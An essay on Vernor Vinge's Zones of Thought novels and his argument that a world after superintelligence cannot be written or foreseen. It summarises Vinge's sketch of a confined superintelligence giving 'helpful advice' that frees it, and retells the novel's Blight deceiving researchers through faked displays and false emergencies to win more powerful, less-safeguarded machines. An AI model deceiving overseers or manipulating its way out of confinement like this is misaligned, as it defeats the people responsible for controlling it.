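# The Zones of Thought: Vernor Vinge's fictional galaxy and the unknowability of superintelligence

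## Why Vinge thought a world after superintelligence could not be written

The Zones of Thought are four concentric regions of a fictional Milky Way, each with its own upper limit on intelligence and technology. The American novelist Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) introduced them in a long story, "The Blabber" (1988), and used them in the novels *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) and *The Children of the Sky* (2011). Almost no thought is possible near the galactic centre, while minds far beyond any human one live in the outermost region. Earth lies in between, where people can think but cannot build a machine that outthinks them. Over some twenty-five years of writing, Vinge had come to believe that honest science fiction about the far future was no longer possible. He invented this galaxy so that he could keep writing it.

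Vinge, the son of two geographers, grew up in East Lansing, Michigan. He trained as a mathematician, took his doctorate at the University of California, San Diego, in 1971 and began teaching mathematics at San Diego State University the next year. *Vernor Vinge, innovative science fiction novelist, dies at 79* (Sandomir, 2024) reports that he moved to computer science after he started "playing with real computers". For most of his career he wrote in the summers and over Christmas, and his output was small. *True Names* (1981), a novella about hackers who meet under false names in a shared virtual world, made his reputation. *A Fire Upon the Deep* won the Hugo Award, one of science fiction's main prizes, in a tie with Connie Willis's *Doomsday Book*, and two later novels won it outright. He retired from teaching in 2000 to write full time. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, he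 published only two very short pieces after 2011.

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for expecting one in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that designing machines is one of the things clever people do, so a machine cleverer than any person could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

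Vinge used the term "technological singularity" for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which human models of the future stop working. He first used it this way in 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference, and first put it in print in a short opinion piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The word comes from mathematics and physics. Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* excerpts the *Omni* piece, in which Vinge compared the transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant only ordinary progress, running very fast. For Vinge, the singularity required superhuman intelligence. Without it, he later wrote, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never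 properly absorbed. That world would be odd and full of gadgets, but a novelist could still describe it.

### The chimpanzee and the letter

Vinge ran into the problem as a teenager. According to Hugo Book Club Blog (2024), he wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, in his last year of high school. It appeared in the March 1966 issue of *Analog*, which John W. Campbell edited. According to Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!*, the bookworm is Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee whom surgeons have raised to about human intelligence and whose brain has a wireless link to a computer. A reviewer at The Alexandrian describes it as the story of someone who gets Google plugged straight into the brain, including the files of the Pentagon and the CIA.

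Vinge could write Norman's thoughts without much trouble because Norman starts out as a chimpanzee, and the surgery raises his reasoning to about the author's own level. A sequel in which the same operation works on a person would be harder to write, because that person would start at the author's level and end up somewhere above it. Vinge only touched on the consequences of operating on a person at the end of the story.

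Vinge never wrote the sequel, which would have been about the first amplified human. In a note to the original story in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, he called the sequel the "important" story and recalled that he had once tried something similar. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

The anecdote has changed in retelling. In some versions Campbell turns down a proposal for the sequel itself, which is not quite what Vinge described. *YouCannotWriteThatStory*, a short web essay from 2005, gives different wording ("I can't write that story. Nobody can!") and suggests Campbell may simply have meant that Vinge couldn't sell that story, at least not to him. This suspicion has some merit, because Campbell had already published A. E. van Vogt's *Slan* and plenty of other fiction about superhuman people, as Classics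 of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) also objects. He had even written such a story himself, so he cannot have meant that no superhuman may ever appear in a story. The reading that fits his record as an editor is that nobody can write the story Vinge had tried, in which the reader follows an amplified mind at full strength. Whatever Campbell meant, Vinge later gave his own reasons.

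Vinge was struck that an ordinary step, extrapolating from the existing link between brains and computers, had led him to a future he could not imagine. He concluded that every writer who imagines an intelligence greater than the human one will reach the same limit, and that human history will reach it too. He used Mark Twain and a dog to explain how this differs from older kinds of change. A bright man like Twain could have predicted television with enough information and time, but even a very bright dog could not, because it lacks the kind of mind that could use them.

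Vinge was still using Twain a quarter of a century later, with a goldfish in place of the dog. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he imagined bringing Twain to the twenty-first century by time machine. He thought Twain would catch up in a day or two and probably enjoy himself, but that nobody could explain the same world to a goldfish. The dog version is about prediction, which people constantly fail at, even for inventions they would understand at once if they saw them. The goldfish version is about understanding, since the goldfish could not make sense of the future even with a patient guide to show it around. This is the bolder claim, and the analogy illustrates what a gap in kind would look like without proving that one exists. Vinge's critics disputed in 1998 whether humans stand to a superintelligence as a goldfish stands to humans.

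### The opaque wall

Vinge made this argument most fully in March 1993, a year after *A Fire Upon the Deep*, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) opened with the forecast that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

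Vinge thought that the first to feel the effect were perhaps the writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in specific stories what technology may really do. More and more, he wrote, they "felt an opaque wall across the future". Writers such as Olaf Stapledon, whose *Star Maker* runs through the whole history of the cosmos, could once set the incomprehensible millions of years ahead and use all the centuries before it for human stories. Now even the most careful extrapolation reached the unknowable in the near future. Galactic empires might always have belonged to post-human beings, but Vinge was sad to find that interplanetary ones now did too.

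The dates support that last remark. Settling several planets and ruling them as one state would, by any sober estimate, take humans far longer than the thirty-seven years between 1993 and 2030, the outer edge of Vinge's forecast. By the time humans could found such an empire, superhuman minds would have been at work for generations. The empire might come sooner, since Vinge expected developments that people had put a million years off to arrive within the next century, but only if superhuman minds built it. Either way, the empire would belong to them, and there would be no good reason for a human to captain its ships.

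Vinge did not set the argument out as premises and a conclusion. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. A hard science fiction writer begins with existing technology and follows it where it leads. Dropping a likely development because it spoils the plot is cheating.
2. Followed honestly, technology leads to superhuman minds. Vinge listed four routes: computers that become intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the user becomes superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Laws against such work would merely ensure that someone else got there first, since every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage.
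3. These minds arrive before the starships and the empires do.
4. Once they exist, they shape events. They do the inventing, and they do it faster than people can follow.
5. The author cannot think as they do, and so cannot work out what they would want, say or build.

It follows that the author of a story set late enough has no way to work out its most important events.

The fourth step matters because a superintelligence that sat in a laboratory and answered questions would be no great obstacle to a novelist. Good's machine was close to that, and Vinge thought Good had seen the runaway clearly but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, he wrote, would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Eric Drexler, the writer on nanotechnology, had proposed confining such machines and using only results that people had examined.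 Vinge replied that if you were locked in your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, you could surely, over some years of your own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He also expected that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it visibly less able than one without them, and that human competition would then favour the dangerous kind. Both arguments are quick sketches, and someone who rejects them could keep the superhuman minds in the story as servants and let the human characters go on running things.

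For the last step Vinge separated two ways of being superhuman. A "weakly" superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind running very fast, like the prisoner in the house. A "strongly" superhuman mind differs in more than clock speed. He asked his audience to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. The distinction matters to a novelist, because an author can fake speed by spending a month on a reply that the character gives at once. Nothing comparable helps with strong superhumanity. More time gives the author more of the author's own thoughts. Vinge remarked that most speculation about superintelligence pictured the weak kind, and he believed the best guesses about the later world would come from thinking about the strong kind. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, later condensed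 this limit on authors into what he named Vinge's Law: a character cannot be significantly smarter than its author.)

Vinge also complained about the pace of change, which is easy to confuse with his claim about the wall. He told Salon (1999) that when he began writing, it was easy to have ideas that would not come true for twenty or thirty years, but by the end of the century he could hardly keep ahead of the engineers. In the 1993 essay he estimated that ideas became widely known in eighteen months, when it had once taken decades, and admitted that he might simply be losing his imagination with age. A writer who cannot keep up with events can still understand them when they come. Vinge treated the faster pace as a sign that the singularity was near. He may be right, but a faster pace is not evidence that the world after the singularity would be incomprehensible.

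### Writing and forecasting

Vinge's reasoning mixes two claims. The first is that a human author cannot write the thoughts of a mind far better than the author's own. The second, which can be called the unknowability claim, is that humans cannot understand or predict superhuman minds or the world they make. In its strong form, humans can know nothing of that world in advance, while in its mild form they can foresee it much less well than people foresaw past changes.

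The claim about writing would hold even if nobody ever built a superintelligence, because it does not depend on any forecast about technology. A novelist with no gift for mathematics, for example, cannot fill a great mathematician's notebook with new theorems. The unknowability claim is about the real future and needs much more support, because people can sometimes predict the results of thinking they could not do themselves. A newspaper reader in 1805 who could never have drawn up one of Napoleon's battle plans might still have correctly predicted that he would win.

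In the 1987 note, Vinge moves within a few sentences from a character he could not write to a whole world passing beyond human understanding. In interviews he usually gave the unknowability claim in its strong form. He explained in *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995) that he chose the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In a 2003 interview for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity".

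In the 1993 essay, though, Vinge made specific guesses about life after the singularity, even though he said he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two afterward. He expected strongly superhuman beings to communicate at widely varying bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing. He also expected them to copy and merge pieces of themselves, so that a self might grow or shrink to suit the problem. He concluded that the usual frame of good and evil would fit such beings badly because it assumes isolated, unchanging minds with thin connections between them, though he thought some notions of ethics would still apply. These guesses may be wrong, but they fit better with the mild form of the claim. His black hole metaphor does too, since he noted in the *Lightspeed* interview that a few types of information do come out of a black hole.

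In the same interview, Vinge described another limit to the claim. He had once told a friend in robotics that the future would be unintelligible. The friend accepted the rest of Vinge's account, but said the future would be intelligible to someone riding the curve of increasing intelligence, which he intended to do. Vinge agreed that although the later world is closed to "the likes of you and me", people who had amplified their own minds along the way might find it clear enough.

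That is little help to a novelist, because the limits apply to both writer and reader. Vinge told Blaschke that neither he nor his present-day audience is post-human. Even if an amplified author wrote an accurate novel about amplified people, today's readers would be in the position of the goldfish. This is also why the difference between the strong and the mild form matters less to fiction than to philosophy. A few general facts about the future are useful to a forecaster, but a novelist also has to work out details such as the characters' everyday conversation.

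### The ways out

Vinge thought writers could still approach the subject. In the 1987 note, he wrote that the best they could do was to creep up on the singularity and "hang ten at its edge", like a surfer at the front of the board. He took Campbell's letter as practical advice to keep supermen offstage or find some condition in which they are still manageable. A writer can show them as children, as Wilmar Shiras did in *Children of the Atom*, or in disguise, as Campbell did in "The Idealists". Vinge added a possibility that Campbell had not mentioned, the senile superman, which an episode of the television comedy *Quark* had used to very funny effect.

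These work because the child is not yet more intelligent than the reader, and the senile superman no longer is. A superman in disguise has to behave like everybody else in company, so the author mostly has to write ordinary behaviour. But all three are ways of handling a character, and they suit a story in which one superhuman, or a handful, lives in a world that is otherwise the reader's own. A writer cannot disguise a whole civilisation, so they are much less use when superhuman minds run the economy and do all the science.

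Vinge had a cruder remedy for a whole world. In the *Omni* piece he wrote that a story set more than a century ahead "needs a nuclear war in between" if its world is to remain intelligible. Twenty years later he told Blaschke more generally that an enormous disaster can throw people back to a lower level of technology, which gives the author mixtures of old and new that a human being can describe. His novels of the 1980s use related devices. In *The Peace War* (1984) a central authority holds technology down by force. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) the characters spend long periods in stasis and come out on an Earth that the rest of humanity has long since left behind. The singularity, or something like it, happened while they were away, and none of them can say what it was.

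In Vinge's view, a catastrophe would delay superintelligence for less time than one might expect. In the *Lightspeed* interview he was surprisingly hopeful about recovery, because survivors would know that an advanced civilisation was possible and would have ruined cities to mine for metal. He had come round to the novelist David Weber's opinion that, if people survived at all, parts of the Earth could be back at nineteenth-century technology within one human lifetime. If so, the survivors' grandchildren would soon be approaching superintelligence again, and an author who wants thousands of years of human history would need repeated catastrophes to prevent it.

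A writer could also suppose that the singularity never comes, a possibility Vinge took seriously. In 1993 he described a future in which computer hardware stopped improving in the early 2000s because people could not automate its design, leaving very powerful machines that never woke up. He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be an end of progress. But he did not expect it to happen, so a hard science fiction writer who shared his views would have to set the story in a future they did not expect.

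None of these remedies gave him the book he most wanted to write. He told Blaschke that he liked both hard science fiction and stories on Stapledon's scale, with interstellar empires, but found that the two conflicted. A disaster that removes the superhuman minds also removes the starships. A story that keeps the starships but ignores the minds breaks the rule that makes the fiction hard. He had trouble imagining any plausible interstellar civilisation that had not already passed through a singularity, and he thought modern space opera could manage one only with "some almost fantastical assumptions".

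The zones are an assumption of that kind. Vinge told *Lightspeed* that superhuman intelligence is simply impossible in certain parts of the galaxy, and he called this "a magical assumption". It keeps his forecast for technology but changes the universe in which technology develops. Superhuman minds can exist in this galaxy, but they cannot function where the human characters live. Because the limit varies by region, one story can also include several levels of technology at once, which an author would otherwise have to spread over centuries of progress. Discussing his work-arounds with Blaschke in 2003, Vinge called the zones "the gimmick I used in my space operas" and described them as "a very tunable restriction on progress".

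## The four zones and what each one permits

Vinge devised the zones before he wrote *A Fire Upon the Deep*. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, he recalled that when he wrote "The Blabber" over the Christmas break of 1987–88, he had worked out most of the background but few details of the novel. The story is set on a planet that emigrants from the American Great Lakes have settled. According to *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017), the story's Slow Zone already has the two most important rules, that nothing travels faster than light and that no superhuman mind is possible. Although written first, "The Blabber" is a sequel to *Fire*. *A Deepness in the Sky* is set some 30,000 years before *Fire*, and *The Children of the Sky* about a decade after it.

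In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, human researchers from Straumli Realm, a young civilisation in the upper Beyond, open a five-billion-year-old archive just inside the Transcend and wake a hostile Power, the Blight. One ship escapes, carrying sleeping children and a possible weapon against the Blight, the Countermeasure. It lands on the medieval world of the Tines, doglike creatures who think in packs. Ravna Bergsndot, a human who works at Relay, a communications hub, sets out to reach it on a trading ship with two plantlike aliens and Pham Nuwen, a man from the Slow Zone whom another Power has rebuilt as its agent. They arrive just ahead of the Blight's fleet, and Pham sets off the Countermeasure, which pushes the Slow Zone outward by thousands of light-years and destroys the Blight along with thousands of civilisations.

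Vinge left an unusually full record of how he arrived at the rules. Since 1979 he had typed comments to himself into his manuscripts, on lines that began with a caret so they would not print, and by the end they made up about a quarter of the *Fire* file. ClariNet published the novel with these comments in 1993. Templeton, who ran the company, put their length at 70,000 words. Regehr, in *A Fire Upon The Deep*, counted about 1,500 annotations and found many too terse to follow or tied to drafts that Vinge had dropped.

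Vinge warned that the notes were tentative and that later books might contradict them. For example, he guessed in the notes that *Fire* takes place at least 14,000 years after 1988, but he later set a prequel 30,000 years before *Fire*, with humans already flying between the stars, so the true figure must be more than twice his guess. (A review on Slashdot gives 38,000 years.) The notes are good evidence of what Vinge was trying to do, but weaker evidence about the galaxy in the finished books.

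### From the core outward

The zones roughly follow the distribution of the galaxy's mass, so thought is most limited where the stars are densest. EBSCO's summary compares the nested shells to a child's spinning top. Vinge's characters call away from the core "up" and toward it "down", and a traveller can also go up by leaving the galaxy's disk, as the builders of Relay did. The Beyond includes the stars about four-fifths of the way out. Nearly everything more than 40,000 light-years from the centre is in the Transcend. The real Sun is about 26,000 light-years out, well inside the Slow Zone.

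In the Unthinking Depths, around the core, neither brains nor machines can manage more than minimal intelligence. Minds dim gradually as they approach. Machines suffer sooner and worse than brains, so a crew that strayed inward would lose its automation first and then the intelligence needed to turn the ship around. The idea has a precedent in Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), as Clute (2020) points out in an introduction to the novel. In Anderson's book, the solar system drifts out of a region that has always hampered electrical and chemical processes, and everyone on Earth becomes cleverer. Anderson's region lies in the solar system's path, whereas Vinge divided the whole galaxy into permanent zones.

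People in the Slow Zone can think as well as people do now. Their computers may be fast and their programs large and surprising, but nobody can build a machine with a mind. Walton, in *A Finite Future* (2011), adds that working nanotechnology is also impossible there. No ship or signal can travel faster than light. Interstellar travellers use ramscoops, ships that collect interstellar gas and burn it for fuel, and they spend most of the voyage frozen in "coldsleep". Pham Nuwen spent a whole career travelling this way and met only three nonhuman species.

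Vinge wrote in 1998 that plenty of neat things happen in the Slow Zone stories, but technical progress levels off within a few hundred years, and people look back on the late twentieth century as the "era of failed dreams". They have no way of knowing why the dreams failed. Walton observes that the Slow Zone is the universe to the characters of *A Deepness in the Sky*, because none of them has ever been outside it. Pham dreams that there may be something better at the galaxy's core, but that is the wrong direction. SF Encyclopedia notes that the whole novel takes place close to the border of the Beyond, though its characters never learn this.

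The Beyond is the crowded part of the galaxy. Ships there travel faster than light by making many small jumps, and their drives work better the farther out they go. Ravna expects to cover the 21,000 light-years from Relay to the Tines' world in about thirty days, an average of nearly thirty light-years an hour, although two light-years an hour is a good speed near the bottom of the zone. Messages also travel faster than light. The Known Net has linked the civilisations of the Beyond in one form or another for billions of years, though few of those civilisations have lasted more than a million. New peoples keep coming up from the Slow Zone to replace the ones that die out or move on.

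Communication in the Beyond is fast, but bandwidth is low. Relay's main transceivers are swarms of antennas spread over several light-years, each antenna ten thousand kilometres across. Even with these, the best link its engineers can promise Ravna's ship is thirty kilobits a second, about the speed of a good home modem in the mid-1990s. The Net therefore carries mostly text. Each message has a header listing the languages it has passed through, since a message between distant species may have been translated several times.

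### How clever a machine can be in the Beyond

Readers disagree about machine minds in this zone. According to SF Encyclopedia's entry, artificial intelligences in the Beyond "can be superhuman", while Clute claims only that they can become conscious there. Part of the trouble is that Vinge's characters use the word "automation" for both a door controller and a god. He noted beside the prologue that he needed one general term for computer systems and chose "automation" because "system" already had too many meanings in a story full of planets.

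Conditions also vary widely within the Beyond. Relay, in the Middle Beyond, receives more than 100,000 messages a day from the newsgroups on the Blight, about a tenth of which concern humans. The company's software is fairly good at discarding repetition and some of the nonsense, but questions that require an understanding of human nature go to Ravna, who spends about half her working time on them. Visitors from the High Beyond wear headbands that link their brains to computers. The links work poorly at Relay, but most of the visitors refuse to take them off, and Ravna thinks of them as creatures who "teetered on the edge of transsapience", or more-than-human thought. She describes factories at the very top of the zone as close to sentient.

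Ravna gives her best clue to the limits of machines in the Beyond when she explains to Pham how the Straumli researchers probably went wrong. She supposes that the first machines they built in the Transcend would have been more effective than anything in the Beyond, and that some would have been "near or beyond human complexity". If so, the best machines in the Beyond cannot be far above the human level. Vinge (1992) makes the same distinction in the prologue, set just inside the Transcend, by writing that automation "here might mean something more, far more, than human".

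Automation can be more capable the farther out one goes. In the Low Beyond, it is useful but unreliable. In the Middle Beyond, it surpasses people at narrow jobs but needs them for judgement. In the High Beyond, it comes close to a human mind and perhaps, at the very top, slightly passes one, especially when a living brain is part of the system. SF Encyclopedia's description is fair for this outermost part of the Beyond but misleading for the rest. Minds that far exceed the human one are possible only in the Transcend.

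### Past the top

Vinge's prologue, set in the Transcend, shifts from human to machine timescales within a few pages. For months the researchers follow instructions from the archive and build a network that is faster than anything at home. Their own computers become front ends to the new devices. When the Blight expands, more changes in ten seconds than in ten thousand years of a human civilisation.

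The Transcend permits such a mind, but a zone only sets an upper limit, and someone still has to build a machine that reaches it. The fleeing humans have an armed frigate whose computers are the best that "little minds could make". The Blight gets its agents aboard by flashing a laser at one of the ship's sensors, but on that hardware they are "not even human equivalent", although the ship is still in the Transcend.

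Ordinary physics still applies. The laser cannot melt steel at that range. The frigate is nearly a light-second away, and once its drive has begun to discharge, no software can stop it, so the Blight can only watch the ship destroy itself. In a 1996 mailing-list exchange about the novel, Damien Sullivan said he liked that Powers use tools, as people do, and do not move matter by thought. Crosby (1996), who disagreed with him about nearly everything else, agreed with this except in the case of the Countermeasure.

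### Where the borders lie this week

A zone border is hard to detect from a distance, harder to map, and prone to move. Travellers near the bottom of the Beyond follow newsgroups that report on its condition. Ravna has just read that the border is unusually active when she tells the surviving boy, Jefri, that she will reach him in about thirty days. She thinks there is about a one per cent chance that the voyage will take more than sixty. The borders are steadier over very long periods. The Net's oldest records show the same zones billions of years ago, perhaps in slightly different places.

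Ships that work near the border, which spacers call "bottom luggers", therefore have the spines of a faster-than-light drive and, underneath, the streamlined hull of a ramscoop, with coldsleep berths for the crew. A shift in the border can leave such a ship a light-year or two inside the Slow Zone. If its ramscoop reached a third of the speed of light, two light-years would take six years. The crew would get home, but their cargo and skills might be badly out of date.

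Whether trade goods work also depends on location. Some things can only be made near the top of the Beyond but still work lower down, such as certain "sapient devices" and the antigravity fabric that Ravna's contemporaries use for lifting and landing. These are the most valuable physical goods in the Beyond because the people who buy them cannot make them. Many other imports don't suit the place where they end up, including many designs on the Net that worked for the people who posted them.

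### One ship on the way down

The trading ship in *Fire*, the *Out of Band II*, makes almost the whole descent. Its owners, the plantlike aliens Blueshell and Greenstalk, have recently come to Relay from Straumli Realm, in the High Beyond. In his notes, Vinge allows about fifteen days for that flight.

Relay is only in the Middle Beyond, where the technologies most closely tied to the mind and body are the first to degrade. Links between brain and computer become less efficient. Artificial immune systems, presumably useful higher up, are more trouble than they are worth. In the bar where Ravna meets the owners, the décor can fool the eye but can no longer act directly on the customers' minds. Machine translation still works, but imperfectly. When an angry passenger speaks, a brooch on his jacket delivers the translation after a pause, in a flat voice. When he loses his temper completely,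 it stops translating. Vinge worried in his notes that even this was "too good" for the Middle Beyond. He meant the machines to handle particular pairs of languages, and not perfectly.

The engineers at Relay then rebuild the ship for the bottom of the Beyond. Its new broad drive spines work poorly in the Middle and High Beyond but will match anything in the Low Beyond if the right kind of simple computer controls them. The ship will have little memory there and few of the library's programs will run, so Ravna has to decide what to take and what to leave at the far end of the thirty-kilobit link. The owners load physical stores, which reminds her of a medieval adventure.

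The Blight attacks Relay before the final checks, so the ship leaves in a hurry. Five months later, its damaged drive is making a quarter of a light-year an hour in space where it should make two. Even the damaged parts had failed gracefully higher up, but as the ship descends, the faults begin to set one another off. The cabin where Greenstalk is recovering from an injury can no longer produce the artificial surf her species likes, and Ravna has to make do with the sound of it.

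A few weeks from the Tines' world, Pham tries to install a rewritten set of control programs. Within half an hour the ship has vented half its water into space and the workshop is on fire. The status displays repeat old reports that everything is well, and the vents that feed the fire will not close until Blueshell suggests a workaround. The crew loses its only armour and the landing boat's more advanced automation, and the main rocket can now accelerate the ship at only 0.4 of Earth's gravity.

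The zone was not the only cause of this. The ship had missed its final checks, and Pham, who had come to distrust his alien shipmates, had filled its software with traps. Vinge admitted in a note on the scene that the fire let him take away exactly those abilities of Pham and the ship that had been causing inconsistencies elsewhere in the plot. The milder failures, in the drive and the cabin, may better show what the Low Beyond does to a machine, though damage from the attack contributed to those too.

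By this stage people have to do much of the work that automation does higher up. Jefri, an eight-year-old who has learned to talk to the packs, interprets all of Ravna's dealings with Steel, one of the local rulers. He cannot know that Steel is lying to him.

The novel shows the drop into the Slow Zone twice. The first time, in a chapter that Clute remembers as terrifying, the Slow Zone overtakes a ship, which then escapes. Inside the zone, the faster-than-light drive and the link to the Net do not work, so a crew must rely on the ramscoop, the coldsleep berths and their own minds. The second time, after Pham sets off the Countermeasure, escape is impossible because the new border lies thousands of light-years away. The *Out of Band II* is now confined to the Slow Zone, and its surviving passengers settle among the Tines.

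### Creatures of the deep

On Relay, Ravna tells Pham that the Beyond and everything below it are like a deep ocean. Its inhabitants swim in the depths, and the Powers live at the surface. The Powers are superior to the creatures below but cannot effectively reach them. They fish, and they sometimes poison the upper waters with something that nobody below understands. Useful wreckage also drifts down, which is how Ravna explains the antigravity fabrics. She says the depths are mostly safe, and she thinks human-like minds would probably not exist without the zones.

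She introduces this by asking how long a fish would have to study to understand human motives. She admits that the analogy isn't good, but calls it "the only safe one". Vinge's goldfish, which no patient guide could teach about the modern world, makes the same point. The ocean adds distance to the comparison, because a fish at the bottom of the sea is a few kilometres from the nearest boat, while a goldfish in a bowl is at its owner's mercy.

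Unlike a fish that comes to the surface, a civilisation that rises through the Beyond can change into something that belongs at the top, and many try. Superior computing wins almost any war or commercial contest, as Blueshell tells Pham, and the best computing is always farther up. Races are therefore always migrating outward in the hope of building their utopias. They use better and better machines until they cross into the Transcend, where they become Powers or, in Ravna's phrase, "their prey". The people still in the Beyond mostly just stop hearing from them.

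Vinge leaves the final step vague, as he had to, but his characters understand the danger well. The Net's archives hold many recipes for crossing safely. The most important parts of these recipes will not run in the Middle or Low Beyond, so nobody can test them there, and even a malicious one calls for only ordinary caution. Experimenters can test a recipe only in the Transcend, where it becomes sentient on the hardware it requires and can outwit them.

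Ravna guesses that the Straumli team would have followed a series of more or less intelligible steps while watching for deception. Eventually one of the new devices would have leaked into the laboratory's network and begun to distort what the staff saw. After that, the most careful researchers would look incompetent, false emergencies would seem to require more powerful machines, and each new machine would have fewer safeguards than the last. She has never seen the laboratory and is working from a hundred similar cases. The prologue confirms her main point, since the Blight lies to the humans through every camera and every message from home. Some of the staff do see through the lies, which she had not expected.

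A Power seldom troubles anyone far below, partly because it cannot take its full mind there. Old One, the Power that rebuilt Pham, stays in the Transcend and controls his body from a distance. The last time it does so, it takes over three of Relay's great transceivers. Later it leaves some of its programs in Pham's brain, where hours of trance may produce a single instant of thought at a Power's level. Crosby thinks Old One needed a human agent because it could not go down to the Slow Zone itself.

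Most Powers also have no reason to come. Ravna's colleagues regard them as variously malevolent, playful or indifferent, and nearly all have better things to do than exterminate "cockroaches in the wild". The Blight is so alarming because it does take an interest. It governs people in the High Beyond as if they were its fingers, but it can reach the bottom only by sending crewed ships, so it is slow enough for the *Out of Band II* to stay ahead of it.

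### Natural or made?

None of Vinge's characters knows where the zones came from. The zones are older than the oldest records on the Net, and they follow the distribution of matter, as a natural effect might, though a builder could also have had reasons to arrange them that way. Walton goes somewhat further than the novel by writing as though superhuman beings certainly divided up the galaxy and only their motive is a mystery.

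The evidence that someone built the zones comes at the end of the novel. The Countermeasure moves a border by thousands of light-years, so somebody once understood the zones well enough to control them. Crosby quotes Pham's dying thought that the device was "designed by something beyond the Powers", perhaps by "Cloud People" whom it may now be signalling. This would mean that there is at least one more level above the Transcend. It does not quite follow that the same beings made the zones, since they could have learned to control zones that already existed. Pham also says "maybe", and he is dying with the remains of a Power in his head.

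Vinge came closer to an answer in 1998, when he replied to critics of his ideas about superintelligence. One of them, Michael Nielsen, had compared the relation between humans and superhuman minds to that between bacteria and humans. Building on this comparison, Vinge suggested that people might not recognise such a creation as an intelligence at all, and might take it for "just another force of nature". He gave the zones in *A Fire Upon the Deep* as an example, in brackets. On that reading, there may be an intelligence in the zone boundaries, which the people who post daily reports on their movements have mistaken for weather.

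## What the zones would have to change about computation

Vinge never explains how the zones act on a computer or a brain. In February 1997, some readers on the newsgroup rec.arts.sf.written were guessing at mechanisms. The computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter (1997) replied in *Re: Fire on the Deep, zones?* that their guesses were all wrong, because each would only make machines faster or slower by a fixed factor, and he thought no fixed factor could produce the effects in the novel. He pointed out that Vinge taught computer science, and concluded that Vinge had based his cosmology on the theory of computation instead of physics, more or less as a joke.

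### Steps and sizes

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with its size. Suppose one method takes n³ steps for a problem of size n, which is polynomial growth, and another takes 2ⁿ, which is exponential growth. At size 10 they take about the same number of steps, 1,000 and 1,024. At size 100 the polynomial method takes a million steps, which a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. The exponential method takes about 10³⁰ steps, and the same machine would need about 40 trillion years to finish them.

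A complexity class is a set of problems grouped by this kind of growth. The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps. The class NP contains those whose answers it can check in a polynomial number of steps, whether or not it can find them. One NP problem is to determine, from a list of who knows whom in a large country, whether there is a group of ten million people who all know one another. A computer can check a proposed group fairly quickly, but every known way of finding one takes hopelessly long in the worst cases.

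This problem is NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. A problem at least that hard is called NP-hard, whether or not it is in NP. Most specialists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

On Pearlmutter's reading, each zone lets real machines solve a different class of problems in a reasonable time. In the Slow Zone that class is P. In the Beyond, machines can solve harder and harder NP-hard problems the farther out they are. In the Transcend, they can solve even undecidable problems, which no ordinary computer can solve however long it runs, such as the halting problem of determining whether any given program will ever stop. In the Unthinking Depths, machines cannot solve even all of P, only problems whose solution time grows like a power of the logarithm of their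 size. A machine working one step at a time could not add two long numbers there, because it would run out of time before it had read all the digits.

Pearlmutter also thought he saw hints of a cause, a particle that inhibits computation. The particles would form a solid in the Depths, a liquid in the Slow Zone and a gas in the Beyond, thinning to a vacuum in the Transcend. This would explain why the border between the Slow Zone and the Beyond has waves and foam, like the surface of a sea, while the top of the Beyond fades out gradually. The idea fits the border between the Depths and the Slow Zone less well. Pearlmutter calls that border abrupt, but minds in the novel dim gradually on the way in.

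### A cargo of random numbers

His best evidence is that the *Out of Band II* reaches Relay carrying part of a one-time pad, a string of random bits that a sender and a receiver both hold. The sender combines each bit of a message with the next bit of the pad, and the receiver uses the same pad bit to recover the original. If they never reuse any part of the pad, the scrambled message could stand for any text of the same length, so no amount of computing will help an eavesdropper.

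But a one-time pad has to be as long as all the messages it will ever protect, and someone has to deliver it safely. *The One-Time Pad Edition* calls this a courier problem and gives the hotline between Moscow and Washington as an example. The hotline ran on one-time tape, which the two governments exchanged through their embassies.

In the novel, a security company at Sjandra Kei, a human civilisation in the Beyond, splits the pad into three parts and sends them with different shippers by different routes. The buyers need all three parts, and a thief with two of them would learn nothing. The complete pad would cover the needs of a dozen worlds. But the *Out of Band II*, the ship carrying one part, stops in Straumli Realm on the way, so the buyers no longer trust that part, and its few grams of random data are now worthless.

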